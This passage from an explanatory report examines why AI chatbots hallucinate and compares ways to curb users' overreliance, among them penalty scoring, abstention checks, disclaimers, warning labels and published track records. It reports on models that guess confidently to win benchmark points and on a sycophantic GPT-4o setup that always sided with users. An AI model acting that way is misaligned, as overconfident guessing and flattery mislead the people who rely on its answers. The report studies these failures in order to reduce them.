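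The team also removed a necessary detail from each question. One question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer. When they answered, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They mentioned that something was missing, or stated what they had assumed, in only 5.7% of the answers. Wrong answers to incomplete questions included a hedge about as rarely as other wrong answers.

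Sadi and colleagues told the models to be accurate and concise, which may have discouraged hedging, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. The leading commercial models may do better. But a user who doubts an AI answer only when it sounds unsure will miss most errors from models like those tested.

### Why models guess

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Many models rarely do, and in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way developers test them. The team, mostly from OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

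Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues calculate that after its first stage of training a model will invent dates for at least about a fifth of them. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

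Their remedy is to take points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For example, a three-point penalty makes it worth answering only above 75%. Take again Model A, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong, and Model B, with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 questions declined.

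| Points lost per wrong answer | Answering pays above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −40 |

Model A wins only when errors are free. With a nine-point penalty, even Model B would have done better to decline every question.

Penalising errors is an old idea. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when an error would have serious consequences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up article in *Nature*, using four leading models of late 2025 and the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple check for doubt, in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and declined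 to answer if they disagreed.

The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the models' scores with and without a one-point penalty. They cover the version of the test in which the questions did not mention scoring.

| | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
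| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right one. That is a much better trade-off than a blanket warning offers, and it doesn't depend on users noticing anything. But all four models scored lower on plain accuracy, the figure companies usually advertise, so a developer that judged the check by that figure would drop it.

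Stricter limits on a model's error rate lead it to withhold more correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that most leading models seldom decline to answer, so they answer more questions but have a high error rate.

Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check. They kept answering questions they were too likely to get wrong, a clear sign of overconfidence.

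### What developers publish

OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the December 2025 version that Kalai and colleagues cite, rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't give the size of the gaps, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 goes further by reporting a "net score", the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. This score favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, a threshold that suits a quiz better than a question about drug doses.

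OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the later GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often.

Developers still make very different choices. Live in the Future, a technology website, lists "hallucination rates" from a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience for three models of spring 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, so out of 100 questions it answered about 37 wrongly and declined about six. The website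 divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, but the correct figure is about 0.65.

All this research scores models, so it may miss how people react when a model abstains. When a model declines doubtful questions, its remaining answers are more accurate, and users' existing trust in them is better founded. But users might also come to trust those answers too much. In the experiments with GPT-4.5, students who had seen only correct answers from the assistant had almost no defence against its first error.

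### Disclaimers and labels

ChatGPT displays a notice that it "can make mistakes". The same notice accompanies every answer, so it can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. At best, it could lower overall trust among people who trust ChatGPT too much.

A general disclaimer may not lower trust at all. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 508 people in Germany saw a conversation where a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Those who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided beforehand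 would matter.

More than half of the participants (55%) failed a question about what the study had told them about the chatbot's sources, so many had probably ignored the disclaimer. Excluding those who failed did not change the result. Participants' ratings were linked far more strongly to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

Everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was true, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made people doubt correct information, yet the researchers would have counted it as effective. The study shows that people disregard a general notice, but not whether such a notice would protect them from a false answer.

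More specific warning labels can slightly lower trust in a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. The chatbot always took their side. Some people saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version of this warning also mentioned harm to relationships. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. Neither clearly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

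The contrast in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered trust, but these estimates were just imprecise enough that they could be due to chance. The team had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. Both these reductions and most of the changes in opinion were smaller than that, though the results can't rule out a reduction of 0.15 in people's belief that they were right. It seems safer to conclude that the labels had very little effect of any kind.

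One reason may be that people already know what the labels tell them. Ryser and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents had heard of hallucinations. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5% of users accepted at least partial responsibility for checking AI answers, but 70.1% checked them only sometimes, rarely or never. Teaching people more about AI may not help either. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, a short lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

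Warnings on particular answers would be more useful than a warning on every answer, but they are less common. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, about one in six answers contained a hedge.

### Asking people to look for faults

Asking people to find a chatbot's faults for themselves is a possible alternative to warnings, but it may not reduce their trust. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the United States looked for problematic or unfair replies in 551 conversations with a chatbot and flagged any they found. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem.

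According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Many used a round of trick questions as their own audit and considered the chatbot reliable if it passed. They tended to test for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for a crime, which developers have usually tested already, and they missed subtler biases.

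It is reasonable to trust a system more after it passes a test, but a few conversations are a very small test. If 2% of replies have a serious fault, someone who sends ten messages has an 82% chance of seeing none. The exercise also worked least well for people who already trusted the chatbot, who needed it most, because they were less likely to flag anything.

Everyone in the study did the same exercise, so trust may have risen just because people spent time using a helpful chatbot. The researchers also asked mainly about bias and harm, not factual errors. A guided search, with examples of questions the chatbot is known to get wrong, might lower trust instead. On this evidence, inviting people to test a chatbot as they please looks more likely to raise unwarranted trust than to lower it.

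### Making people answer first

Friction means making it slightly harder to accept an AI answer, for example by asking people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In an experiment cited by Steyvers and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

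That experiment used a decision aid, not a chatbot that argues for its answers. The students who talked with GPT-4.5 also answered first, and many still gave up right answers. Answering first evidently doesn't protect people from a persuasive chatbot, though the students might have done even worse if they hadn't.

For many questions, people have no answer of their own. The interface could instead prompt them to check a source, but the value of checking depends on when they do it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people checked websites no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Prompting people on every answer would waste a lot of their time on correct ones, and limiting prompts to doubtful answers would require a good confidence signal, as stated uncertainty does.

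### Feedback and published track records

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people's reliance follow a chatbot's accuracy, but it didn't help them judge individual answers. Feedback is also hard to provide, because a company that could reliably tell which of its chatbot's answers were wrong would have corrected them.

A published track record could show people how accurate a chatbot is without their having to wait for feedback on its answers. For example, a chatbot might state that independent checkers found 94% of its geography answers and 80% of its answers on recent news to be right. Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing a chatbot's track record changes which answers people accept.

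Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that telling users which subjects a model is weaker in could help them judge its answers. The models they tested gave wrong answers to 57% of specialist questions and 34% of general ones. At those rates, the type of question alone separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the models' own hedging. A user who knew only that the models were worse at medicine and law would therefore have judged their answers slightly better than one who relied on the hedging. However, the size of the gap in error rates depends on the questions, and many of the specialist ones came from a test built around popular misconceptions.

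A track record can't separate right from wrong answers within a topic. Someone who rejected all the specialist answers would have avoided 57% of the errors but lost about a third of the right answers. People would do better to use the record to decide when to check. The record would also need frequent updates, since each new model would make the old figures obsolete. An outside body would need to produce them, because companies that chose their own questions could easily choose ones their models answer well.

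### Whether users want more honest answers

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid several of these measures. Before release, companies train models on people's ratings of replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training can then teach a model to sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that this process also explains why models whose internal confidence is fairly accurate write overconfident explanations. Another cause they suggest is that, once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

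In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the explicit warnings made people 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations less inclined to use the chatbot again. That would be a small loss for a company, but the warnings did little to protect anyone. People also trusted Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot less.

Experiments with weather probabilities and self-correcting chatbots showed that people don't always penalize honesty about uncertainty. Raters who prefer confident answers usually don't find out which answers were wrong, but businesses that have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes do, and they may want a model that declines to answer more often.

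The market also seems to leave developers some freedom to build models that decline to answer. According to Live in the Future, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 on a general index of ability and GPT-5.5 scored 60, yet Claude was much more willing to decline when it lacked the right answer. If customers insisted on an answer to everything, a large company would find it hard to sell such a model. People probably do prefer confident answers when they compare single replies, but there is little evidence that this preference decides which chatbot they use for years.

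### The measures ranked

Abstention has the strongest evidence, because it removes errors before anyone can accept them and counts of right and wrong answers are available for four leading models. Stated uncertainty ranks second because it has worked with human readers, but only when the model's confidence indicated how likely it was to be right. The last two measures rank lowest because experiments found that they helped little or made things worse.

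| Rank | Measure | Effect on wrong answers accepted | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstaining when two attempts disagree | Two to four fewer for each right answer lost | Some lost |
| 2 | Wording or numbers that match the model's confidence | Fewer in one medical experiment; none in forced-choice questions | Loss depends on how good the confidence signal is |
| 3 | Feedback on which answers were right | Fewer from bad systems, but more from systems with a good record | People use accurate systems more |
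| 4 | Making people answer first | Fewer with a decision aid; unclear with chatbots | Little evidence |
| 5 | Track records by topic | Untested with chatbots | Untested with chatbots |
| 6 | General disclaimers and warning labels | Little or no change in behaviour | Could lower trust in right answers too |
| 7 | Asking people to look for faults unaided | Unmeasured, but trust rose even when people found faults | Unmeasured |
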